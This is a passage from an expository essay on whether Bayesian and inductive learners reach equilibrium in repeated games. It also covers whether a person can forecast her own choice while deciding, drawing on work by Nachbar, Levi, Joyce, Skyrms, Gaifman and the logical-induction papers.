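Eight years earlier, Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, had proved a much more hopeful theorem. Their players also repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs and maximise their earnings. They start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually in use, the players learn to predict play accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. It is enough for each player to start by giving the other's true strategy some positive probability, however small, a condition economists call a grain of truth.

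Suppose the opponent is repeating heads, heads, tails. The matcher initially gives this pattern a probability of 0.001 and a fair coin 0.999. Every round that fits the pattern doubles its odds. After ten rounds she thinks the pattern slightly more likely than not, and after twenty she gives it 99.9 percent.

The same thing happens with any strategy that has a grain of truth. If she gives his true strategy an initial probability w, the probability she gives any record is at least w times the probability given by someone who knew his strategy. Her total surprise, measured by −log p as in Narveson's exam, can therefore exceed that person's by at most log(1/w). For w = 0.001 this is 6.9 nats, about as much as learning the results of ten coin tosses. This limit applies to the total over infinitely many rounds, so her forecasts cannot keep missing by any fixed amount.

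*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the condition with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and defect from then on. The best reply to such a belief is another strategy of the same kind, so both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth and they learn to predict each other.

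Depending on their initial beliefs, though, they may cooperate forever or end up defecting forever. In both cases they have learned successfully, since each player correctly forecasts what the other does. A player who defected early never finds out whether the other would have cooperated for another hundred rounds. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees accurate forecasts of the play that occurs, but players who forecast accurately can still earn quite little.

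Their theorem is consistent with Foster and Young's because Foster and Young's players lack the grain of truth. For example, if each player thinks the other plays heads with some fixed unknown probability, each will almost always respond with a definite action, which changes as the forecasts change. Neither then plays the kind of strategy the other considers possible.

### Why reasonable beliefs leave out the best strategies

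Nachbar's main result explains why this mismatch is hard to avoid. In his simplest example, each player thinks the other follows one of three strategies: always playing heads, always playing tails, or flipping a fair coin every time. Either player would eventually learn to predict any of the three. But none of the three is a best reply to these beliefs, because a best reply has to change as the player learns.

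Suppose both play heads in the first round. The matcher concludes that he always plays heads or is tossing a coin, so she plays heads again. He concludes the same about her, so he switches to tails. She has now seen heads and then tails, which leaves only the fair coin. Heads and tails seem equally good to her, so she may as well stay with heads. From then on he plays tails and wins every round. After a thousand tails in a row she is still certain that he is tossing a fair coin, because she has no other hypothesis left.

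One could give her more hypotheses, including strategies that copy or reverse the other's first move. Her best reply then becomes more complicated too, and Nachbar shows that it always falls outside the set of strategies the players think possible, provided nobody has tailored that set to the game's equilibrium. Such a set doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats the players alike, and includes trivial variants such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. If it includes a randomising strategy, it also includes a non-random one that the randomising might produce.

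For any definite strategy in the set that the matcher might use, the set also contains the swapped version, and she loses every round if her opponent plays it. If she can learn to predict every strategy in the set, she will learn to predict this one, and she will then want to depart from her own strategy. Her strategy was therefore not a best reply to her beliefs. A randomising strategy cannot be a best reply either, because it can be best only if the definite strategies it mixes are also best.

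So a player who optimises must choose something outside the set. In the version of the paper published in 1997, Nachbar concludes that both players end up using strategies that the other had ruled out completely. The result holds for matching pennies however patient the players are. It also holds for other games in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any other), if the players are impatient enough. Nachbar later proved a more general version of the theorem in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003).

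Two players who start with the right beliefs will predict each other well, and Nachbar does not claim otherwise. But in that case, some of the coordination that learning was supposed to explain happened before the first round.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that Nachbar requires players to be able to learn every strategy in the set, when they only need to be able to learn the play that optimising players would produce. In the meeting game, a friend who goes to the station whenever she goes to the café hurts himself as much as her, so she can safely ignore that possibility. Norman shows that learning can succeed in many games where the players' interests agree. In matching pennies, the opponent who plays the swapped strategy serves his own interest, so the objection does not help there.

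Zambrano (2004), in *An Impossible Trinity for Interactive Epistemology*, argues that reasoning from goals does not avoid the difficulty, even though it needs no record. For example, two firms each choose how much to produce, and each earns most by subtracting the output it expects from its rival from 12 and producing half the result. If each expects 4, each produces 4, and both forecasts are right. But if each also thinks its rival would produce 4 whatever the rival believed, each is wrong about how the other decides, since both are adjusting to their beliefs. If the firms allow for rivals who adjust, their own best rules become one step more complicated than the rules they attribute to each other. Zambrano concludes that players can be in equilibrium without having reasoned their way to it.

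### Programs that can ask about each other

In 2016 Leike and colleagues constructed a large class of strategies in which every player can have a grain of truth. It contains every strategy a computer program can carry out, along with the best replies to suitable beliefs over the whole class. Their main tool is a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. A program that can toss coins can use it to check whether a program, given a particular record, will output heads with a probability above p. The program being checked may also use the oracle, and may even be the same program that is running the check.

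The oracle avoids the diagonal argument because it has to answer correctly only when the true probability differs from p, the threshold in the query. When the two are equal, it may answer at random. One can write a program that queries the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be heads than tails, and then outputs whichever the oracle says is less likely. If the oracle always answered heads, the program would always output tails, and the answer would be false. If the oracle instead answers heads half the time and tails half the time, the program also outputs each half the time, so the true probability is exactly one half and the random answer is allowed.

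A player can use the same kind of question to choose her action. She writes a program that outputs heads with probability above one half if heads is worth more to her than tails, exactly one half if they are worth the same, and below one half otherwise. She then asks the oracle whether that probability is above or below one half, and acts on the answer. This gives her the better action if there is one, and a random action if the two tie, because the oracle's answer is then random. In matching pennies, the stable forecast of one half gave the matcher no reason to randomize. She still has no reason to here, but the oracle randomizes for her, with odds that keep her opponent indifferent too.

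Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 paper's proof that such players meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions was incomplete, and they completed it. In any repeated game with computable payoffs, players who know the game and use beliefs that cover this class come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, impatient players end up choosing heads about half the time. Players do not need to know that the others also update by Bayes' rule, although the earlier paper had supposed they did.

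Nachbar's theorem does not apply because the class breaks his condition on randomising strategies. Wyeth and colleagues show this with another diagonal construction. They number all the programs and build a strategy that, in round t, asks the oracle about program number t and does the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic program in the class has a number, and in the round with that number it takes an action that the new strategy has zero probability of taking. So no deterministic strategy in the class can replace this one throughout the game.

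They avoid Foster and Young's theorem differently, by requiring payoffs to be computable instead of allowing arbitrary real numbers. There are only countably many computable numbers, so a number drawn at random from a continuous range is almost never computable. The two theorems therefore cover different payoffs, and which better describes people is a matter of judgement. Every payoff that anyone has written down is computable, but the result still relies on the oracle to arrange exact ties between payoffs, and such ties are fragile.

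No program can compute a reflective oracle. A program can compute a series of guesses that converges on one, but it cannot tell how close the guesses are. More seriously, all the players must use the same oracle, an assumption Wyeth and colleagues admit is hard to justify. They suggest that people who share a culture might come close to meeting it. A shared oracle settles in advance which of many consistent sets of beliefs the players will hold, so Nachbar could fairly reply that much of the coordination has again happened before play begins.

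Players with a grain of truth can also act badly if they don't know what game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always plays heads. The first wins a round when the two choices match, and the second wins when they differ. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0, so the first averages 2/3 and the second 1/3. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. Neither tries, because each believes that any departure from its routine would probably lead to earning nothing ever again. Both accurately predict the results of their current play, but they never collect the evidence that would correct their other beliefs.

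The remedy in both papers is to make the players experiment. In Thompson sampling, a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. When players in the oracle's class do this, the probability that they give nearly best replies approaches 1 over time, even in an unknown game.

### Steady averages and the bar in Santa Fe

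Foster and Young's theorem is about forecasts made by the players, and an outsider may still see great regularity in how they play. Their example is fictitious play, in which each player treats the other's past frequencies as the probabilities for the next round and replies as well as possible. Suppose the matcher starts as if she had seen him play heads 1.5 times and tails twice, and he starts as if he had seen her play heads twice and tails 1.5 times. (The halves prevent ties.) The first 21 rounds then go as follows:

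| Rounds | Matcher | Opponent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tails | tails | matcher |
| 2–3 | tails | heads | opponent |
| 4–6 | heads | heads | matcher |
| 7–10 | heads | tails | opponent |
| 11–15 | tails | tails | matcher |
| 16–21 | tails | heads | opponent |

The streaks keep growing forever, each one round longer than the last. In the long run both players choose heads half the time, both forecasts approach one half, and average earnings approach zero, as in the equilibrium. But neither player ever randomizes. In round 10, for example, the matcher gives heads a probability of 0.52 even though her opponent is certain to play tails. Someone who noticed the streaks could replace either player and win nearly every round.

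Arthur's bar problem, with 100 regulars and a crowding threshold of 60, has the same mixture of regularity and failed forecasts. In his 1994 computer experiments, Arthur made up several dozen kinds of forecasting rule. Some copied or mirrored an earlier week's attendance, and others used the average of the last four weeks or the trend over the last eight. He gave each person a random set of these rules, such as 6, 12 or 23. Every week each person used whichever of her rules had been most accurate so far, and went if it forecast fewer than 60.

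Attendance varied widely over the hundred weeks Arthur plotted, but its average settled at 60. No lasting cycle appeared, because people whose rules detected a cycle acted on it and broke it up. On average, about 40 percent of the rules in use forecast more than 60 and about 60 percent forecast fewer, though the rules in each group kept changing. Arthur explains the balance by supposing that 70 percent of the rules forecast more than 60 for some time. Only about 30 people would then come, which would discredit those rules and favour the ones that forecast low numbers.

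Any forecast shared by all hundred people would be wrong, because they would either all go to the bar or all stay home. Average attendance settles because people disagree and because each week's result changes which people rely on which rules. Inductive reasoners can therefore produce an orderly result without sharing a correct forecast or even having a correct idea of one another.

The steady average of 60 is much less useful to someone deciding whether to go out. It is almost exactly the attendance at which the better choice changes, so an outsider who reports it correctly tells the regulars almost nothing about which choice to make. If each person went with an independent chance of 0.6, the average would be 60 and the bar would be pleasant in about 46 percent of weeks. The average would also be 60 if attendance alternated weekly between 20 and 100, but then five of every six visits would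 be to a crowded bar.

Arthur's simulated regulars also choose their rules by accuracy, but a more accurate forecast can lead to a worse decision. In a week when 59 people come, a regular whose rule forecast 61 is off by only two but stays home and misses a pleasant evening, while one whose rule forecast 10 is off by 49 but goes and enjoys it.

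## Whether you can forecast your own choice while making it

Each regular at the bar in Santa Fe is one of a hundred, so she can forecast the attendance and ignore her own decision. The matcher in matching pennies cannot ignore hers, because her opponent's play depends on what he expects her to do. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that he expects heads. She also thinks that he foresees her choice correctly 90 percent of the time, whichever side she plays. If x is the probability that she plays heads, the probability that he expects heads is

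0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x.

This equals 0.7 only if x is 0.75, so her two opinions about him commit her to a 75 percent chance of choosing heads, even though she is still deciding.

An own-choice forecast is the probability that a person gives, while still deciding, to each action she might choose. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, gives a general formula for such commitments. If E is the event that the opponent expects heads, then

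P(heads) = [P(E) − P(E if tails)] / [P(E if heads) − P(E if tails)],

which here is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. The formula breaks down only if the opponent does no better than guessing, because the denominator is then zero. A slight ability to foresee her is enough. If he is right 55 percent of the time and she thinks there is a 52 percent chance that he expects heads, those figures commit her to a 70 percent chance of choosing heads.

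The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that someone who is deciding should not forecast their own choice. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. The thesis rules out a forecast of 75 percent as well as certainty, along with any other opinions that would imply such a forecast. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, objects to how many other opinions this rules out. He imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he may not give a probability to going to Iraq, he may not give one to her worrying either. The matcher would likewise have to give up one of her two opinions about her opponent.

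### The argument from betting

Many theories of probability measure a belief by the bets a person would accept. If she is equally willing to buy or sell a bet at a price of 90, and the bet pays 200 if it rains, her betting rate is 90/200, so her probability of rain is 0.45. Spohn argued in 1977 that nobody has a betting rate for her own current options.

Rabinowicz reconstructs the argument with a numerical example. Suppose a woman values staying at home 4 more than going to the cinema. Someone offers her a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she goes to the cinema. If she buys the bet and goes, she gains 5, which outweighs the 4 she gives up by not staying at home, so she should do both. Now suppose the bet costs 4 and pays 6. The price is still two thirds of the prize, but she would gain only 2, so she should refuse the bet and stay at home. Her decision changes with the size of the gain even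 though the ratio of price to prize stays the same, so no ratio can serve as her betting rate.

Levi's version uses a bet on the option she prefers. If a bet pays 10 when she stays at home, she can pay any price up to 10 without losing money, because she can make sure she wins by staying at home. Her betting rate for staying at home is therefore 1. If that rate is also her probability, she is certain that she will stay. Levi holds that an option is open to someone only if she is not certain she will reject it, so the cinema is not open to her. The same reasoning applies to every inferior option in any other decision. Principles of rational choice would then have no open options to rule out, so Levi instead rejects the assumption that she can forecast her own choice while making it.

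Rabinowicz replies that she would be unwise to pay 10 if she had any doubt that she would stay, since the best she could do is get her money back. Someone may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be ready to swerve and accelerate, but he had better not accelerate if he might fail to swerve. Levi (2007) answers in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that buying the bet and staying at home is a single option under her control. If she doubts she will carry it out, she is no longer choosing in the sense he means.

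Levi's answer works for a person who makes both decisions at once, but it also weakens the argument. She will pay 10 because she wants to stay at home and can, whatever she believed before the offer, so the bet no longer measures her belief. Hájek makes the same point with an example. He is highly confident that he will sleep tonight, but if someone promised him a million dollars for it, he would probably lie awake worrying. Losing his confidence because of the bet would not mean he had none before.

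Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that might measure an own-choice forecast without disturbing it. The person agrees to trade a bet on her own action at a stated price, without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell it. Suppose her forecast is 0.7 and the bet pays 10. At a price of 6 she would lose 1 on average if she had to sell, and at a price of 8 she would lose 1 on average if she had to buy. A cautious person would agree only at 7. Because she doesn't know which side she will be on, the agreement gives her no new reason to act either way. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely know so little about whether the other party will ask them to buy or sell.

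In the same paper, Levi says that neither he nor Spohn claims that forecasting one's own choice is incoherent without further assumptions. His argument assumes that probabilities match betting rates, that nobody can choose what she is certain she will not do, and that principles of choice must sometimes rule out an option. A person who rejects one of these assumptions can forecast her own choice without contradicting herself. Levi still objects that the forecast would be a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product with no effect on her deliberation.

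### Whether the forecast helps anyone choose

Spohn's version of this complaint is that "the decision maker chooses the act he likes most", however probable that act is. To find it, the decision maker needs to know what is likely to follow from each option. The matcher who faces the 90 percent opponent can work this out without forecasting her own choice, so she uses neither her 70 percent nor her 75 percent. If she plays heads, there is a 0.9 chance that the opponent has foreseen it and plays tails, so she earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average. Tails also earns −0.8.

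She can do this because she knows how often he foresees each of her choices. Suppose she knows only that 90 percent of his predictions come true, whichever side he predicts. To work out what follows from playing heads, she also needs a probability that he has predicted heads. If that is 0.7, her chance of playing heads is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, which is again a forecast of her own choice. Levi accepts this consequence and concludes that such situations are not proper decision problems. That excludes a lot, since people sometimes have to choose knowing how good someone's predictions have been.

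Causal decision theorists would calculate differently even in the original case. They hold that the matcher should judge an action by what it causes, and her choice does not cause her opponent's earlier expectation. If she holds the chance that he expects heads at 70 percent, he plays tails with probability 0.7, so tails earns her 0.4 and heads loses 0.4. But that figure assumed a 75 percent chance that she would play heads, which falls as she leans towards tails. When it reaches 25 percent, the chance that he expects heads is only 30 percent, and the payoffs are reversed. Rabinowicz discusses a similar case, in which a man tries to avoid Death, who is good at predicting which town he will go to. Each time the man inclines to one town, he gets a reason to prefer the other. Rabinowicz argues that forecasts of one's own choice are useful because they help explain this wavering.

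Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives an example with no other player. A man is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. Thirty percent of people like him have a brain lesion that makes their hands shake, so they would miss. Of those with the lesion, 70 percent have the nerve to shoot, compared with 10 percent of the rest. A hit is worth 10 to him, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. At first, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But 75 percent of those who shoot have the lesion, so once he is sure he will shoot, shooting is worth −5. If he is sure he will not shoot, his chance of having the lesion drops to 12.5 percent and shooting would be worth 7.5.

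Joyce thinks the man should not act on the figure of 4, because it leaves out what he has just learned, that he prefers to shoot. He should keep revising his probabilities until further reflection changes nothing. That happens when he gives the lesion a probability of one half, which makes shooting and holding fire equally good. The probability he then gives to shooting is 40 percent if he holds fixed how the lesion affects people's readiness to shoot, and 60 percent if he holds fixed what shooting reveals about the lesion. Joyce prefers 40 percent but has no conclusive argument for it.

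According to Rabinowicz, Spohn replied that such cases assume decision theory describes how people deliberate, which it was never meant to do. This is a fair defence of leaving forecasts of one's own choices out of Spohn's theory, but it does not show that people should not have them. Hájek notes that probabilities are first of all a way to record uncertainty, and someone deciding between two jobs is uncertain which she will take. If one employer raises its salary offer by $10,000, she will naturally think she is more likely to take that job, even before she has decided.

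### Beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce argued in 2002 that forecasting your own choice is essential to acting freely. In his view, a person's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling under the right conditions. If she becomes more confident that she will choose heads, that confidence is evidence that she will. Her confidence rises and falls with how good each option looks, and when she is certain of one decision, she has made it. She can therefore set aside the evidence of her past choices. A matcher who has played heads in three rounds out of four need not start out 75 percent confident of heads, because whatever she comes to believe about this round will be true.

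The right conditions do not always hold. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who tries to do the opposite of whatever a prediction machine shows him. If Bob is himself the machine, good at predicting his own actions and inclined to defy his predictions, his beliefs about his decisions are self-defeating. The matcher's certainty that she will play heads can be self-fulfilling, but it cannot change what her opponent already expects. If she still thinks he is right 90 percent of the time, the probability she gives to his expecting heads must rise from 0.7 to 0.9, although her only new information is about herself.

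### What counts as a credence

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that Levi and Joyce disagree mainly about words. Frank Ramsey, who founded the modern theory of credence in the 1920s, defined a person's credences, the probabilities she gives to things, by the bets she would choose. A bet on her own current action just adds a prize for taking that action, so her response shows what she wants, not what she believes. On Ramsey's definition, she therefore has no credences about the choice she is making. She does have them on Joyce's definition, because he counts a half-formed intention as partly a belief.

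Liu and Price point out that Joyce agrees with Levi on the practical question. Joyce thinks it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should", and that a person who is deciding may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. Finding a system that has credences about its own choices also settles little. For example, a phone could predict its owner's choices from her past purchases, and the owner and phone together would then have such credences.

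*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) traces this agreement to a feature of first-person thought. Suppose a guesthouse owner asks a guest whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to have toast today. While he is deciding, he can answer the second question only by answering the first. A woman at the next table could predict whether he will have toast from his past breakfasts.

Liu and Price also answer an objection from Rabinowicz and Hájek, that a person's forecasts of her own choice would have to vanish when she starts deliberating, even though she has learned nothing that undermines them. They compare this with a detective who was 75 percent sure before lunch that the butler did it, and who is now walking round the garden thinking about new evidence. Reporting the detective's credence as 75 percent would be misleading, and she has not yet formed a new one.

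This makes the gap in her credences less strange, but it doesn't help the matcher. The detective can wait until she has finished thinking, but the matcher wants to know what her opponent expects before she chooses, and on this account she suspends that forecast until she has chosen. Whether she may use the 70 percent in the meantime affects which side of the coin she plays.

### A rule against circular reasons

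Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, proposes that a person's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the options, but not to her own choosing among them. He compares reasons that break this rule to the liar paradox, in which a sentence's truth depends on itself. The rule has an exception for choices meant to send a message, such as when a traveler's friend meets him at the airport so that he will know she chose to come.

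In one of Gaifman's examples, Clive asks Eve for a loan. Eve values getting the money back with interest at 13, getting it back without interest at 7, losing it at −16 and refusing the loan at 0. Her own probabilities for the three outcomes of lending are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Cassandra, who has an excellent record of predicting people, puts them at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Eve averages the two sets of probabilities, with a weight of 0.8 on Cassandra's. Lending is then worth −0.86, which is less than the 0 she gets from refusing, so she should refuse.

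But Cassandra has also predicted that Eve will lend the money. If Eve refuses, that prediction fails and Cassandra's worse record lowers her weight, say to 0.7. Lending is then worth 0.36, so Eve should lend after all. If she lends, the prediction succeeds, Cassandra's weight rises above 0.8 and Eve should refuse, so she will regret either choice.

Gaifman's rule removes the circularity, because under it Eve cannot use Cassandra's advice as a reason for her choice and also use that choice as evidence of how good the advice is. She keeps the weight at 0.8 and refuses. The failed prediction goes into Cassandra's record afterwards and can affect later decisions.

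The drawback is that Eve must exempt one prediction from an otherwise sound inductive rule, that a forecaster who has often been right will probably be right again. The drawback can be greater for the matcher. Gaifman requires a person to treat her choice as independent of any event on which she thinks it has no bearing. If the matcher thinks her choice has no bearing on what her opponent already expects, she must drop the 90 percent. She can then keep the 70 percent without forecasting her own choice, and she plays tails, expecting to earn 0.4. If he does foresee her choice nine times in ten, she will lose 0.8 a round on average.

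Gaifman meets this difficulty in Newcomb's problem. A player may take a closed box, or that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The rule seems to favour taking both, since the money is already there or not. But Gaifman would take only the closed box if players who did so got rich round after round. He concludes that the box's contents don't count as independent of the choice, even though they were settled before it. A reasoner must therefore decide which events to treat as independent before she applies his rule, and enough evidence can change her mind.

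The matcher can avoid this problem within the rule by tossing a coin. Gaifman treats the decision to toss as her choice and the toss as a way of carrying it out, so she can give heads a probability of one half without forecasting any choice of her own. If her opponent cannot foresee the toss, she breaks even.

### A player who has only forecasts

An inductive reasoner may have a long record of her own choices and of how often others foresaw them. On Spohn's and Levi's view, she can use it to forecast what will follow from each action, but not which action she will take. Heads and tails are then tied against the 90 percent opponent. The café and the station are also tied in the meeting game, if her friend foresees her destination 90 percent of the time and goes there. The second tie is harmless because they will meet nine times in ten wherever she goes.

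If Rabinowicz, Hájek and Joyce are right, she may also have a forecast of her own choice, and in the meeting game it can break the tie. Suppose she starts out 75 percent confident that she will go to the café. Her friend then expects her there with 70 percent probability, so the café looks better, and her forecast rises until she is certain she will go there. If she starts at 25 percent, she ends up at the station. In matching pennies, the same kind of revision moves her forecast towards 50 percent, where heads and tails are equally good choices.

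In both games she still has to choose, whatever her forecast. The forecast rises in the meeting game because she wants to find her friend, and without that wish a forecast of 75 percent would give her no reason to go to the café. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a man who has received a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away. He agrees that saving it would be better, but says he is only predicting what he will do. His prediction may be well founded, but he has not yet decided anything. A reasoner who let her record settle her choices would be in the same position, so she has to consult her own goals even if she never uses other people's goals to predict them. Some decision procedures use her goals by letting her pick the belief with the best result from those beliefs about her action that would come true if she held them.

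## Acting on beliefs that make themselves true

If a friend's growing confidence that she will go to the café makes her more likely to go, she might act by settling on a forecast, with no separate step of choosing. But in the meeting game, more than one forecast would come true if she settled on it, so she needs a method for arriving at one of them. The philosopher Brian Skyrms described one such method in his 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*.

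### Small shifts towards the better action

In Skyrms's model, a decision-maker forecasts how likely she is to choose each action and revises these forecasts in rounds. In each round, she works out what each action is worth, given what she expects the others to do, and compares it with the status quo, which is the average worth of her actions weighted by her current forecasts. She becomes more confident that she will choose the actions worth more than this average. Then she considers how the change affects what the others will do, and the next round begins.

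Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, gives a formula for these shifts. An action's gain g is the amount by which it beats the status quo, or zero if it doesn't beat it. If p is her current forecast of the action and G is the total of all the gains, her new forecast is

(kp + g) / (k + G),

where a higher k means that she changes her mind more slowly.

Suppose both friends in the meeting game start 60 percent confident of going to the café, each knows this about the other, and k is 1. The café is then worth 0.6 to her and the station 0.4, so the status quo is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The café's gain is 0.08, and her forecast of going there rises to 0.68/1.08, or about 0.63. Her friend has done the same calculation, so she now expects him at the café with probability 0.63 too. Both forecasts rise to 0.66, 0.70 and 0.73 over the next three rounds, and reach 0.86 after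 ten rounds in all. The friends can get as close to certainty as they like but never reach it, so in practice they must stop when they are close enough.

They can also start out leaning in opposite directions. If she is 70 percent confident of the café and he is 40 percent confident, the first round brings them to 61 and 52 percent, and from then on both prefer the café. If both start at exactly one half, neither place offers a gain, so they stay undecided.

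Skyrms proved that, under strong assumptions about what the players know of each other, deliberation comes to rest exactly at the game's Nash equilibria. One assumption is that each player knows the other's payoffs and can work through the other's calculations. So the friends predict each other from each other's goals, and the model does not show that inductive reasoners could do the same.

A later version looks more inductive, although its observations are imaginary. Each player treats a round of deliberation as if it were a round of play. She deduces from the other player's payoffs which action would currently be best for him, counts that action as if he had played it, and updates by Laplace's rule.

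Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, describes a game in which both versions give a poor result. The first player can take a safe 0.6 or play L or R. If he plays L or R, the second player must answer l or r without seeing his choice. L earns him 1 if she answers l and 0 if she answers r, while R earns him 0.8 if she answers l and 0.2 if she answers r. She wants to answer L with l and R with r. If they start by forecasting each player's actions as equally likely, L and R are each worth 0.5 to him, so he moves towards the safe option. L and R stay equally likely, so she never gets a reason to prefer either answer, and he ends up with 0.6.

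He could have earned 1, so playing R makes no sense for him, because if she foresaw it she would answer r and leave him with 0.2. If she gets to move, she should therefore infer that he played L and answer l. Harper concludes that the model needs some limit on which starting forecasts are reasonable, and in this game the limit comes from thinking about what the players want.

The matcher can deliberate without working through her opponent's payoffs when he foresees her choice nine times in ten, since she knows how his expectations follow her choices. If she starts 75 percent confident that she will choose heads and judges each action by what it causes, her confidence goes to 47 percent, then 49.6, then 49.9, which brings her back to the tie at one half. Skyrms treats her state of indecision as what she would do if she had to act at once, which is to choose heads or tails with equal probability.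 This gets her out of the tie, but only by assuming that her uncertainty can select an action at random, as a coin toss would.

Newcomb's problem shows how much depends on the way her forecasts feed back into the world. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) uses a version in which the closed box contains the million with probability 0.9 if she takes only that box and 0.1 if she takes both. Taking one box is then worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. If she keeps the two probabilities fixed, she becomes certain that she will take one box. Skyrms considered what happens if the gap between them closes as she becomes certain of either choice, because once she knows what she will choose, she gets no further evidence from the choice itself. The options are equally good when the gap is 0.001. If the gap closes in this way, she ends up either certain of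 taking both boxes or stuck just short of certainty about taking one, depending on where she starts.

*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) instead describes a case in which the gap closes with each round of deliberation, however undecided she remains. She then eventually leans towards taking both boxes from any undecided starting point. Skyrms's model therefore does not settle what she should do until someone specifies how her forecasts are related to the world, and she would have to learn that relation somehow.

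### A market in sentences

A logical inductor learns its forecasts, including those about itself. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, designed it for questions whose definite answers take a long time to compute, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. It gives a probability to every sentence in a formal language, including sentences about what a program will output. Such sentences can therefore describe a computerised opponent or the logical inductor's own probabilities.

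The design treats each probability as a price. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and a probability of 0.3 means anyone can buy or sell the share for 30 cents. Traders are programs that read each day's prices and place orders. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

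This requirement means that the price of any given sentence must eventually settle. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and make 20 cents each time, forever. Similarly, if nobody can find a quick way to predict the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents for large n, since traders could profit from any lasting bias. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm simulates more and more traders, gives each a limited budget, and looks for prices at which their combined orders cannot earn more than a tiny amount.

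Such prices always exist because traders' orders must vary continuously with the price. A trader who buys a thousand shares at 49.9 cents and sells a thousand at 50 cents must place intermediate orders at the prices in between. The existence proof uses the same kind of theorem that guarantees a stable forecast for a crowd that responds smoothly.

The restriction matters most for sentences about the prices themselves. One example, for each day n, is the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below one half". At a price of 0.3 the sentence is true, so traders buy shares worth $1 for 30 cents, and at 0.7 it is false, so they sell. A trader could order 100 × (0.5 − price) shares, where a negative order is a sale. It would buy one share at 0.49, sell one at 0.51 and do nothing at 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n tends to one half as n grows. If the sentence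 has another threshold between 0 and 1, its price tends to that threshold.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains this with the example of a friend who owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that at 10 tomorrow morning you will give this very claim a probability below 80 percent. The claim is false if you are confident it is true, and true if you are confident it is false, so your probability ends up very close to 80 percent. It is so close that you cannot tell whether the scanner will show it above or below that threshold, and you think there is about an 80 percent chance that it will show it below, making the claim true.

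As both papers point out, these sentences resemble the surprise test because each is true exactly when the reasoner thinks it unlikely. The students went wrong by looking for a proof. A logical inductor instead gives the announcement a probability that no efficient trader can improve on, although it would be false if that probability were exactly one half.

### What to do with a price of one half

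Suppose the matcher takes her forecasts from a logical inductor. Her opponent reads its prices and plays heads exactly when the price of "he plays heads" is below one half. The price tends to one half, and no efficient trader can find a bias in it. But if she plays heads whenever the price is one half or more and tails otherwise, she loses every round, as she did with the forecaster who announced 0.49 or 0.51.

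He wins because he reads her price more exactly than she can use it. Similarly, if a logical inductor supposes that its own price tomorrow for one of these sentences will be exactly 0.5, it gives the sentence a very low probability, since the sentence would then be false. If it supposes only that the price will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives a probability of about one half. An opponent who saw only the rounded price, and could not compute the rest himself, would have no advantage over the traders.

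The matcher could toss a coin and break even, but the price gives her no more reason to do so than the stable forecast of one half did. Garrabrant and colleagues list as a drawback of their algorithm that it does not make decisions, even about what to think about.

### Choosing the best stable forecast

By contrast, if a sentence is true when its own price is *above* one half, a price near 1 makes it true and a price near 0 makes it false, so the market could settle at either. Beliefs about one's own movements may work the same way. In *agents as webs of beliefs*, Richard Ngo suggests thinking of the nervous system as something that detects the belief "I will move my arm" and then moves the arm. On this view, an action is a belief that comes true because something outside the belief responds to it.

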